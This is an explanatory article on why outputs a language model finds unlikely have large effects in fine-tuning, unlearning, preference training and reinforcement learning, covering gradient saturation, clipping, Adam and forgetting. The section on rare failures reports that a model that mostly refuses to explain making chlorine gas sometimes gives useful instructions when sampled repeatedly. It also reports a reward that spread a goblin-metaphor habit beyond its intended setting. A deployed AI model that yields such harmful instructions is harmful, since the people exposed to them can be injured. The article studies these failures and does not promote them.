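# Low-probability outputs and their outsized effect on language model training

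## What does a model learn from one training example?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. A low-probability output is a piece, or a whole response, to which the model assigns a small probability in its context. Most training methods raise or lower the logarithm of the probability of chosen outputs. The derivative of a logarithm contains the factor one over the probability, which grows as the probability shrinks. On its own, this factor would let very unlikely outputs dominate training, but whether they do depends on the training method. Researchers have traced unstable training runs, lost abilities and changes in unrelated behaviour to such outputs, though models also learn some useful things from them.

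### One prediction and one training step

Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, which often contains a hundred thousand or more. For each token in the vocabulary, the network computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities sum to one.

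*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a four-token vocabulary. The context is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates for the next token are "all", "the", "your" and "that". The softmax function converts their logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The log-likelihood of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is about −0.81 for "all" and −2.51 for "that". The log-likelihood of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' log-likelihoods, and it falls quickly with length. If a hundred tokens each have a probability of one half, their joint probability is about 10⁻³⁰. Nearly every long response is therefore improbable as a whole, so it usually helps more to look at the individual tokens.

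In ordinary training, the target at each position is the token that comes next in the text, whatever the model predicted. If the text continues with "that", then "that" is the target, however small a probability the model gave it. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative log-likelihood of the target, averaged over many positions. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change with each weight in the network, and a gradient step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

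A simplified training step changes the four logits directly, with a step size of one. Real steps are far smaller and change millions or billions of weights. In the simplified step, the target's logit rises by one minus its probability, and every other logit falls by its own probability. The table shows the rounded results for two targets.

| Token | Probability before | After a step towards "all" | After a step towards "that" |
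|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

When "all" is the target, the training step raises its logit by 0.56 and lowers the probability of "that" by only two percentage points. When "that" is the target, the step raises its logit by 0.92, triples its probability, and lowers the probability of "all", the most likely word, by eleven points.

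Both are positive updates, which are steps that raise the log-likelihood of an output. A negative update reverses the sign of the step and lowers the log-likelihood. One negative step of the same size on "that" would take its probability from 8% to about 2%. In a real network, the same weights produce the predictions in every context, so a step that changes the continuation of "So long and thanks for" also slightly changes the continuations of unrelated sentences.

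### Where the outputs come from

How often a model trains on outputs it assigns low probability depends on where those outputs come from. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, distinguishes on-policy training, which samples outputs from the model being trained and scores them, from off-policy training, in which the model imitates outputs from an external source. That source may be a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

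On-policy sampling draws outputs in proportion to their probability. It would pick "that" about one time in twelve, and a one-in-a-million output about once in a million tries. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the tail of the distribution holds so many odd tokens that together they turn up often enough to produce weird sentences, but any particular unlikely output is still rarely sampled.

Off-policy data has no such limit. Thinking Machines trained a model on the company's internal documents, which no outside model had been trained on, so the probability of the right tokens started at practically zero. The training data had to supply those tokens because the model would almost never have sampled them.

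### Five kinds of training

Modern models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The kinds of training that matter most here come later. Some raise the probability of outputs, some lower it, and some do both.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on instructions paired with good responses, written by people or a stronger model. It uses the same loss as pretraining, which only raises the probability of the outputs in its training data. Other outputs become less likely because the probabilities must sum to one.

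Preference training starts from two responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. Methods such as direct preference optimisation combine a positive update on the preferred response with a negative update on the rejected one.

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty on tokens that the developer does not want at a given point, such as those that repeat a phrase that has just appeared. The penalty lowers the probability of those tokens while the ordinary loss still raises the probability of the correct ones.

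Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data (the forget set) from a trained model without changing its performance on other data (the retain set). The simplest version only adjusts the model to lower the probability of the forget set, using the reverse of a normal training update. Many methods also raise the probability of the retain set.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The data are mostly on-policy, since they come from the model itself. One score often covers a whole response, so the feedback is coarse. In an example from Thinking Machines, a model that answers "21" to a maths problem learns that the attempt failed, but not which step went wrong.

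Four of the five therefore involve negative updates. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls them "ubiquitous" in language model fine-tuning and lists as examples unlearning, direct preference optimisation and its variants, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

### Two meanings of "rare"

Researchers use "rare" both for tokens that seldom occur in the training text and for tokens that are unlikely in a given context. The two are easy to confuse, but they have nearly opposite effects on training.

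A rare token gets little training signal in total. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, works this out for input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up when tokens appear in its input. If a token is absent from a batch of training text, its embedding gets no gradient from that batch. In a sample of about 120 million tokens, the rarest tokens occurred once and the most common about a million times. At those rates, the rarest would appear about 1,660 times in a training run of 200 billion tokens, and the most common about 1.66 billion times.

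The rarest tokens appear one-millionth as often as a common token. Jaiswal and colleagues allow the largest squared gradient to be ten times the smallest, and conclude that the accumulated squared gradient of the rarest embeddings is no more than about 1/100,000 of a common token's. This bound relies on an approximation that holds only if the common token seldom appears in a batch, but it would appear about 136 times in each of their batches of 16,384 tokens. Without the approximation, their inequality guarantees only that the ratio is no more than about 1/700.

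The imbalance is still real. The paper's remedy adds learned vectors for each token's identity to every layer of the network. In a one-billion-parameter model, this cut the loss by 0.704 on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.068 on the most common tenth, as one would expect if the rare tokens had received too little training.

The M2 models from the Chinese AI company MiniMax show what a shortage of examples can do after pretraining. Users noticed that the models could not name Ma Jiaqi, the leader of the pop group Teens in Times, even though they had facts about him such as his group and his debut date. The models' vocabulary stores "Jiaqi" (嘉祺) as a single token, which the pretrained model could produce but the M2 models could not when asked about the group's leader. In an investigation published in May 2026, the company found fewer than five examples containing the token in the post-training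 data.

MiniMax compared the weights before and after supervised fine-tuning. The input embeddings had barely changed, which fits the models' continued ability to process the name when it appeared in a question. The damage was in the output vector, which the network uses to compute the token's logit. Before fine-tuning, that vector's nearest neighbours were mostly other Chinese personal names. Afterwards, they also included formatting markers for tool calls and scraps of encoding noise. The softmax probably explains the difference, because it includes every token at every position. An absent token's input embedding gets no gradient, but its output vector still gets a small update that lowers its logit each time another token is the target.

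The company repaired the model by adding only about 500 synthetic conversations that asked it to repeat shuffled lists of tokens, so that each of the 200,064 tokens in the vocabulary was a target at least 20 times. The retrained model produced the name Ma Jiaqi. The lists also reduced the number of output vectors that had turned noticeably away from their pretrained direction (a cosine similarity below 0.95) from 9,805 to zero. On one Japanese prompt, the number of answers containing Russian characters fell from 47 in 100 to one, though nobody had connected that problem with the missing name. Chinese characters in Korean answers fell only from 49 in 100 to 38, and the company suspects mixed-language training data there. Few individual words were tested, but the comparison used the same fine-tuning data with and without the lists, so it is decent evidence that missing coverage caused the forgetting.

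A token can be unlikely in its context even if it is common in the data, and when it is the target, it gets a large signal from that one example. "That" is among the most common words in English, so its embedding gets plenty of training, but after "So long and thanks for" it had a probability of 8% and received the bigger push. A token that is rare in the data can also be likely in its context. When a prompt asked for an introduction to Ma Jiaqi, the unrepaired MiniMax model wrote the name correctly, because the token was no longer improbable once the name had appeared in the prompt.

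Tokens that are rare in the training data are often also improbable in context. In the Apple experiments, the standard one-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 6.67 on the rare tokens, or a typical probability of roughly 1 in 800. Each appearance of such a token pushes the model strongly, but there are very few appearances. The term "low-probability output" refers only to improbability in context, so it covers common words in surprising places as well as rare words. Which outputs qualify can change from one training step to the next as the model's predictions change.

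### Rare failures in deployed models

Developers care about improbable outputs partly because some of them are dangerous. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas usually still has a small probability of explaining it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that repeatedly sampling responses to a request that the model mostly refuses can sometimes yield useful instructions. Tests typically cover hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. At a billion requests, a failure with a one-in-a-million probability would occur about a thousand times.

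Developers can partly anticipate such failures. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful output for each test request, even when none appeared, and extrapolated from the highest values. They used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. OpenAI took a more direct approach, analysing about 1.3 million real conversations to track 20 categories of undesired behaviour. Even a sample of that size would contain only one or two instances of a one-in-a-million failure.

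Once a developer knows of a failure, the usual response is more training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes alignment, meaning the shaping of the model's own behaviour, as the "primary lever" against misaligned conduct, with monitoring as an additional layer. But training seldom affects only the behaviour the developer targets. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's overuse of goblin metaphors to a reward that the company applied only when training a "Nerdy" personality setting. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but as the habit grew under the setting, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it. The episode shows that training applied in one narrow setting can change a model's behaviour well outside it. Nothing in the episode depended on the goblin metaphors being improbable,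 so it is not evidence about low-probability outputs in particular.

A dangerous output with a probability of one in a million is harder to train away than a verbal tic. The model will almost never produce it in on-policy training, so the developer has to supply examples from another source and then lower a probability that is already close to zero. The aim is to make the output even rarer without changing the model's other behaviour.

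## Does the training signal really grow as an output becomes less likely?

The training signal grows as a token becomes less likely, but only up to a limit, and a token with a probability of 10% is already close to that limit. The derivative of log p contains the factor 1/p, but the softmax function contributes a factor of p, and the two cancel. The remaining signal depends on 1 − p, which cannot exceed 1.

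### How the two factors cancel

Write p for the probability of the target token. The chain rule gives the gradient of its logarithm:

∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

Under softmax, ∇p shrinks as p does. If it kept its size, the right-hand side would grow without limit. The probability is p = e^z / S, where z is the target's logit and S is the sum of *e* to the power of each logit. Raising z changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising the logit of a competing token with probability q changes p at the rate −pq. Both rates contain a factor of p, so a token that starts at one in a billion gains almost nothing in absolute terms from a small change to any logit.

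Dividing by p leaves 1 − p for the target's logit and −q for each competitor's. For the whole vocabulary at once:

∇ log p (with respect to the logits) = one-hot target − predicted probabilities

The one-hot target is a list of zeros with a one in the target's position. The simplified training step on "So long and thanks for" used this rule. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) derived the same formula in *Straight to the Gradient* while studying why language models repeat themselves. The signs in their version are reversed because they differentiated the loss.

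The cancellation is special to the logarithm. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) shows that for any loss f(p) that falls as p rises, the gradient on the target's logit has size −f′(p)·p·(1 − p). For the usual loss, −log p, the factor −f′(p)·p equals one, so the gradient approaches one as p approaches zero. With a loss of 1 − p, that factor would be p, and the signal from very unlikely tokens would vanish. With a loss of 1/p, it would be 1/p, and the signal would grow without limit.

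### A signal that saturates

The length of the whole logit gradient also depends on how the competitors divide up the remaining probability. Its square is (1 − p)² plus the sum of the competitors' squared probabilities, which themselves add up to 1 − p. That sum of squares is smallest when all the competitors are equally likely and largest when one of them has all the remaining probability. For a vocabulary of N tokens, this gives

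√(N/(N − 1)) · (1 − p) ≤ length ≤ √2 · (1 − p)

as Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. With 100,000 tokens, the factor on the left is 1.000005, so the length is at least 1 − p and at most 41% more. The upper end applies when the model is confident of a single wrong answer. In the four-token example, the gradient for "that" has a length of 1.08, between bounds of 1.06 and 1.30.

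| Probability of target | 1/p | Loss, −log p | Gradient on target's logit, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.000000001 | 1,000,000,000 | 20.72 | 0.999999999 |

Unlikely outputs produce much larger training signals than outputs the model already predicts well, but the signal barely grows as an unlikely output becomes even less likely. A target with probability 0.001 gets about 100 times the logit gradient of one with probability 0.99. A target with probability one in a billion gets only 0.1% more gradient than the one at 0.001, although its loss is three times as large. Most of the increase in gradient has happened by the time the probability has fallen to 10%.

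Saturation also limits how quickly a model can learn an extremely unlikely token. The loss −log p is a convex function of the logits, so a gradient step of size one taken directly on the logits can lower the loss by at most the squared length of the gradient, which never exceeds 2. Raising a token's probability to one half therefore takes at least eleven such steps from one in a billion, and at least four from 0.001.

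### From the logits to the weights

Training changes the logits by changing the network's weights, so the gradient with respect to the weights must be bounded too. The upper bound carries over if the gradient of any single logit with respect to all the weights has a length of at most B, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) assumes. The gradient of log p is the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits, so its length is at most 2B, however small p is. For a response of H tokens, the limit is 2HB. The limit for one token can be tightened to 2B(1 − p), because the target's own term partly cancels.

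The lower half is harder. Yang and colleagues extend both bounds to the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. They use each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. Their assumption is that the smallest and largest singular values of layer j's Jacobian, which measure how much it can shrink or stretch a vector, lie between two positive constants, c_j and d_j. The gradient at an inner layer then lies between

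(product of the c_j) · |w| · √(N/(N − 1)) · (1 − p) and (product of the d_j) · |w| · √2 · (1 − p)

where the products run over the layers above it and w is the weight function. In supervised fine-tuning w is one. In reinforcement learning it is mostly the advantage, a measure of how much better a response scored than the others to the same prompt.

These bounds can be very wide. If each of thirty layers multiplied lengths by between 0.9 and 1.1, the two products would differ by a factor of about 400, so two tokens with the same probability could have gradients of very different lengths. The proposition therefore does not prove that a less likely token always has a larger gradient inside the network. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence for that, since they measured gradients over all the weights and found them roughly proportional to 1 − p.

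The assumption also fails at the output layer. In the models that Godey and Artzi (2026) trained for *Lost in Backpropagation*, this layer turns 4,096 hidden values into 49,152 logits. During backpropagation, it compresses 49,152 numbers into 4,096, so some logit gradients disappear entirely and no positive lower bound can hold. In five existing model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that the discarded part had 95–99% of the length of the whole logit gradient. The discarded and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the surviving part has about 14–31% of the original length. In Llama 3.1 70B, the push towards the observed token kept its direction.

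This compression does not affect the output layer's weights. Their gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the layer's input vector, so its length is the product of the two lengths. If training updates that layer and the model does not share its weights with the input embeddings, the total gradient is at least 1 − p times as long as that input vector. *ProFit* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, derives a lower bound of the same kind for all the weights together.

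### Where one over p does appear

A saturating gradient limits how strongly a model learns from an output each time training presents it. The factor 1/p does apply, however, to how often training presents that output.

In on-policy training, the model samples a token with probability p a fraction p of the time, and each sample contributes 1 − p to the token's own logit, before multiplying by any reward. The average contribution per position is therefore p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for a token at 0.001, 0.25 for one at 0.5, and 0.0099 for one at 0.99. In a supervised dataset, by contrast, a token appears as often as the data's author used it, and each appearance of a token at 0.001 contributes 0.999.

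The policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning for language models, makes the comparison exact. For a reward r(y) on each output y, it is

average, over y sampled from the model, of r(y) ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of y. Supervised fine-tuning on a demonstration y* follows ∇ log π(y*), with no sampling. To compare them, write the supervised gradient as a sum over every possible output, with an indicator that equals one for y* and zero otherwise:

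∇ log π(y*) = Σ 1[y = y*] ∇ log π(y)

Then multiply and divide each term by π(y):

∇ log π(y*) = Σ π(y) · (1[y = y*] / π(y)) · ∇ log π(y)

A sum weighted by π(y) is an average over samples from the model. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a policy gradient in which the reward is one for reproducing the demonstration exactly and zero for anything else, and each sample's reward is weighted by 1/π(y).

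In this identity, the sampling probability cancels the weight and the logit gradient stays bounded, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. If p is 0.001, an on-policy learner would sample the token once in a thousand tries and multiply its gradient by 1,000. On average, this gives the same gradient that fine-tuning computes directly, which is about one. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who derive the identity in *On the Generalization of SFT*, misread it when they conclude that the gradient becomes "excessively large" if the model gives a demonstration low probability.

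*GFT* (2026) adds that fine-tuning, seen as reinforcement learning, has high variance. This would be true if training sampled outputs and used only those that matched the target. The variance of the weights on its samples would then be 1/p − 1, or 999 for a token with probability 0.001. But fine-tuning doesn't sample outputs, because the dataset supplies every target. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same gradient as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset with every advantage set to one. Since this description has no 1/p factor, that factor cannot be what makes the gradient large.

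Wu and colleagues are still right that the two kinds of training differ. Fine-tuning gives an unlikely output 1/p times as much influence as on-policy learning with the same reward would. They remove that extra influence by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Li and colleagues note another difference, which reweighting single tokens cannot remove. The text before each target also comes from the demonstration, so the model trains in contexts it might never have reached on its own.

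The 1/p factor is especially misleading for whole responses, because a response's probability doesn't determine how large its signal is or which tokens the signal comes from. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has about the same joint probability, 10⁻³⁰, as one with 90 tokens at 0.99 and ten at 0.001. The weight 1/π is therefore about the same for both, but the gradients on the target logits add up to 50 in the first response and only 11 in the second. The ten unlikely tokens account for 92% of the second total.

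Unlikely tokens can still do harm in on-policy training, because they are sampled rarely but produce a large signal when they are. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examined 160 responses by Qwen2.5-Math models to mathematics problems and found that 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, was close to zero for most tokens. Most sampled tokens therefore carry almost no signal, and the few unlikely ones carry much more.

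### Raising and lowering are not mirror images

A single negative update is a positive update with its sign reversed, but over several steps the two behave very differently. The table below shows the simplified step applied repeatedly to "all" in the four-token example, in one case to raise its probability and in the other to lower it.

| Step | Probability before, when raising | Change in logit | Probability before, when lowering | Change in logit |
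|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | +0.56 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.64 | +0.36 | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| 4 | 0.81 | +0.19 | 0.03 | −0.97 |

A positive update minimises −log p, which has a floor of zero, and its gradient shrinks as the loss approaches that floor. A negative update minimises log p, which has no floor, so its gradient rises towards a maximum as the output becomes less likely. Even when the output's probability is one in a billion, the gradient on its logit still has a magnitude of almost 1. The gradient stays bounded, so the danger is that it keeps pushing the logit down without fading.

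On-policy training penalises an output less often as it becomes less likely, because the model samples it less often. By the fourth step, the model would produce "all" only about once in 36 tries, so on-policy training would seldom penalise it again. In a fixed dataset, however, a rejected response or a passage from a forget set comes back in every pass, however unlikely it has become, and the downward pressure on its probability continues unless the method's weight function reduces it or the developer stops training.

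Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, falls between these cases because it takes several steps on the same batch of samples. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that its gradient contains an extra factor, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For a penalised token with current probability p, the gradient on its logit is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which grows as p falls towards one half and shrinks below that. PPO also sets a penalised token's gradient to zero once the extra factor falls far enough. In the paper's experiments, gradients shrank during supervised fine-tuning as the targets became more likely, whereas gradients for penalised tokens under PPO grew until this cutoff stopped them. The extra factor shrinks these gradients only temporarily, because it returns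 to one whenever the model draws a new batch.

### Averaging, clipping and Adam

Yang and colleagues note that a reinforcement learning update averages gradients over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so whether an unlikely token dominates depends on how many other tokens there are and the directions of their gradients. If every gradient pointed in the same direction, one token with probability 0.001 would contribute as much as about 100 tokens with probability 0.99. If the gradients of the more likely tokens pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and matching the unlikely token would take about 10,000 of them.

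Developers often limit the size of updates with gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, describe the common practice of clipping only once, after adding up the gradients of the whole batch. This gives a batch with extreme examples less influence compared with other batches, but the same examples dominate within the batch because clipping shrinks every example's contribution by the same factor. An example that contributes nine-tenths of the gradient before clipping still contributes nine-tenths afterwards.

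Clipping each example's gradient separately changes how much the examples contribute relative to one another. Suppose two gradients point the same way, with lengths of 9 and 1. If each is clipped to a maximum length of 1, they contribute equally. Nobile and Grohs note that computing separate gradients takes a lot of computation, so developers have used this method mainly for privacy, to limit how much any one example affects the model. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, they also tried clipping each small part of a batch before adding the parts together, which takes less computation than clipping every example. They found that this could work better than clipping once at the end.

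Wrongly labelled data offers a test, since a model often assigns low probability to a wrong label. In *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues examined the intuition that clipping keeps a model from relying too heavily on any single example. They found that outliers still influence the gradient of a linear model after standard clipping, according to *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024). *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites the same work as evidence that clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels.

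Menon and colleagues recommended clipping the derivative with respect to the predicted probability instead. That derivative is −1/p, the factor that softmax normally cancels. If a developer caps its size at 10, the gradient on the target's logit becomes 10p(1 − p) for p below 0.1. A target with probability 0.001 then gets a gradient of about 0.01 instead of 0.999. The logit gradient was already bounded without the cap, and adding the cap shrinks the signal from very unlikely targets toward zero.

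Other evidence favours ordinary clipping. *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) deliberately mislabelled part of its training data. With 30% of the labels wrong, the model trained with clipping reached 73.7% accuracy on test data and beat the one trained without it, and the advantage lasted until half the labels were wrong. Clipping affected the mislabelled examples significantly more often than the others. The experiment used zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients by comparing losses at slightly different weights, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training. It need not conflict with the earlier results, because clipping separates hard examples from easy ones better in smaller batches, and with one example per batch, ordinary clipping is the same as per-example clipping.

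Most developers then pass the averaged gradient to Adam or one of its variants. Adam is an optimiser, a rule that turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) explains that this brings the gradient to roughly plus or minus one, so the learning rate sets the size of the step. Kingma and Ba, who introduced the method in *Adam* (2014), noted that rescaling the gradients leaves the updates unchanged. *Unit Scaling* (2023) specifies that this holds only if the scaling factor is the same at every step.

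Adam therefore removes the overall scale of the gradients but not the differences between batches. Suppose a weight usually receives gradients of about 1, all in the same direction, and one batch produces a gradient of 100. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the weight moves about three times its normal distance in that step, rather than a hundred times, and the running average of gradients carries part of the increase into later steps. The large gradient also raises the running average of squared gradients, so for roughly the next thousand steps, an ordinary gradient on that weight has less than half its normal effect. An isolated surprise can therefore weaken what the model learns from later, unsurprising examples.

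The same division makes positive updates shrink less than their gradients do as the model learns its targets. Adam divides the gradients by a running average of their size, which shrinks too. Adam also can't rebalance examples within a batch, because it uses only their average gradient.

Adam does help with tokens that are rare in the training text, as opposed to unlikely in context. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that under plain gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam and methods that use only the sign of each gradient were less sensitive to this imbalance. They reproduced the pattern in image classifiers and linear models, which suggests that it comes from the imbalance rather than anything specific to language.

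## Why does imitating unlikely text make a model forget?

Supervised fine-tuning often weakens abilities unrelated to the training data. A model trained on mathematics may get worse at following instructions or at working out what a pronoun refers to. Researchers call this forgetting and disagree about its cause. Some blame the mismatch between the training text and what the model would write itself, whatever the size of the gradients. The evidence favours this explanation, although much of the mismatch shows up in tokens the model considers unlikely. Others blame the large gradients that these tokens produce.

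### Tokens that contradict a confident model

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, looked for the tokens that do the damage. For each target token, they recorded the model's probability and the entropy of its whole prediction,

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one or two tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many.

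When the model generated text itself, unlikely tokens came mostly at high-entropy positions, where it spread probability over many options. Fine-tuning data from another source had many unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions, where the model strongly predicted a different token. Diao and colleagues call these tokens "confident conflicts" and give the example of a model that predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". The conflicts in their data were largely specific names, rare technical terms and noise. They were not necessarily mistakes or human choices, since a much larger model had written the mathematical solutions and the researchers kept 19,000 that reached the correct answer.

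A pilot experiment masked the loss on tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, which nearly eliminated the forgetting that ordinary fine-tuning caused. But the experiment compared this only with masking no tokens, so it doesn't show whether masking other tokens with equally large gradients would have helped as much.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to gradient size. They argue that a contradictory target produces a very large gradient when the model is confident and a smaller one when it is uncertain. But for a target of a given probability, the logit gradient is at most about 41% longer when the model is confident in a single rival than when it is uncertain.

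The direction of the gradient differs much more. When the model is confident in a different token, training lowers the logit of that learned token by as much as it raises the target's, whereas when the model is uncertain, training spreads the decrease across thousands of logits. This may be why confident conflicts disturb existing knowledge more than other unlikely tokens do.

### Weighting by entropy

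The full method replaces the mask with a weight on each token's loss. The weight is the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20 so that it runs from 0 to 1. For a target token with a probability of 0.001, the weight is about 0.003 if one other token has all the remaining probability and close to 1 if twenty others share it equally.

The table shows average scores before training, after ordinary fine-tuning and after entropy-weighted fine-tuning. The general score covers tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

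| Model and training task | Task: before | Ordinary | Weighted | General: before | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, maths | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, maths | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
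| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The weight prevented 35% to 78% of the loss in general scores and lowered the task score by at most one point. Some of these averages depend heavily on one test. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on maths, its pronoun score fell by 10.7 points, while the other two general scores fell by 0.6 and 1.5. The researchers also picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

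### Which tokens should count for less?

Entropy weighting assumes that a model's confident predictions are worth protecting. Other weight functions rest on different assumptions.

Wu and colleagues' Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's loss by its probability p. This suits data in which an unlikely target is usually noise or one of several acceptable wordings, so copying it exactly teaches little. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 mathematical solutions and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 15.9% to 18.0%, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 31.6%. The tests don't measure forgetting in other subjects, but ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on a set of mathematical olympiad problems from 15.9% to 12.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.1%.

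Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, offer a way to see how cautious this weight is. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards a distribution that gives the target a probability of one. Multiplying the loss by a weight w has the same gradient as pushing it towards a mixture:

w · (one-hot target) + (1 − w) · (the model's current prediction)

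If w is p, this mixture gives the target token a probability of 2p − p². Training therefore pushes a token's probability from 0.5 toward 0.75, but from 0.001 toward only about 0.002.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, derive a weight that favours tokens of middling probability. They treat a demonstration as one sample from the many responses an expert might give, so the model should match the expert's probability for it rather than push it to one. Write log-odds(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)). If the expert would produce an output with probability p* and the model gives it p, the best adjustment is log-odds(p*) − log-odds(p). The training data do not reveal p*, so they replace it with a constant, 0.93, which is close to the average probability that several models gave the tokens of their own correct answers. The resulting weight on the supervised loss is

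p · max(0, 2.59 − log-odds(p))

where 2.59 is the log-odds of 0.93. The next table compares the gradients on the target's logit, which equal the weight times 1 − p.

| Probability of target | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

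The InfoSFT weight is largest for targets with a probability of about 0.57. The paper's proof that InfoSFT beats the other two methods assumes that every target has a probability below about 0.13, so it does not cover the targets that get the most weight.

On the MATH500 problem set, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 66.2% with InfoSFT, 61.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 59.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Wu and colleagues, however, had found Dynamic Fine-Tuning better than ordinary fine-tuning with the same model and dataset. The rankings probably differ because Wu and colleagues sampled answers at random from the model's predictions, whereas Sabbaghi and colleagues took the most likely token at each step for this score. Dynamic Fine-Tuning reduces the model's entropy almost to zero, which protects it from unlucky samples but also makes its attempts alike. Given eight sampled attempts per problem,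 the model solved 81.1% of the problems at least once after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.0% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Some of Dynamic Fine-Tuning's apparent gain in mathematics therefore comes from reduced randomness, but not all of it, since it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 12 points on the 7B version of the model even without sampling.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested forgetting. They trained a 7B model on chemistry questions or tool use with several learning rates, for one or two epochs (passes through the data), and plotted its scores on the new task against its scores on older skills such as coding. InfoSFT gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on both tasks. In tool use, ordinary fine-tuning reached the highest score but also caused more forgetting.

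*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) argues that discounting unlikely tokens works when the model already knows the subject well, and that the ordinary loss works better when it does not. Medical experiments by Xie and colleagues partly support this. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 48.5% to 40.4%, while weighting by p kept it at 47.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, which began at only 22.6%, reached 47.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 38.6% with the p weight. But the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which began at 20.9%, did better with the p weight. A low starting score is a poor guide to which loss to use, because it can also mean that a model fails to format its answers correctly.

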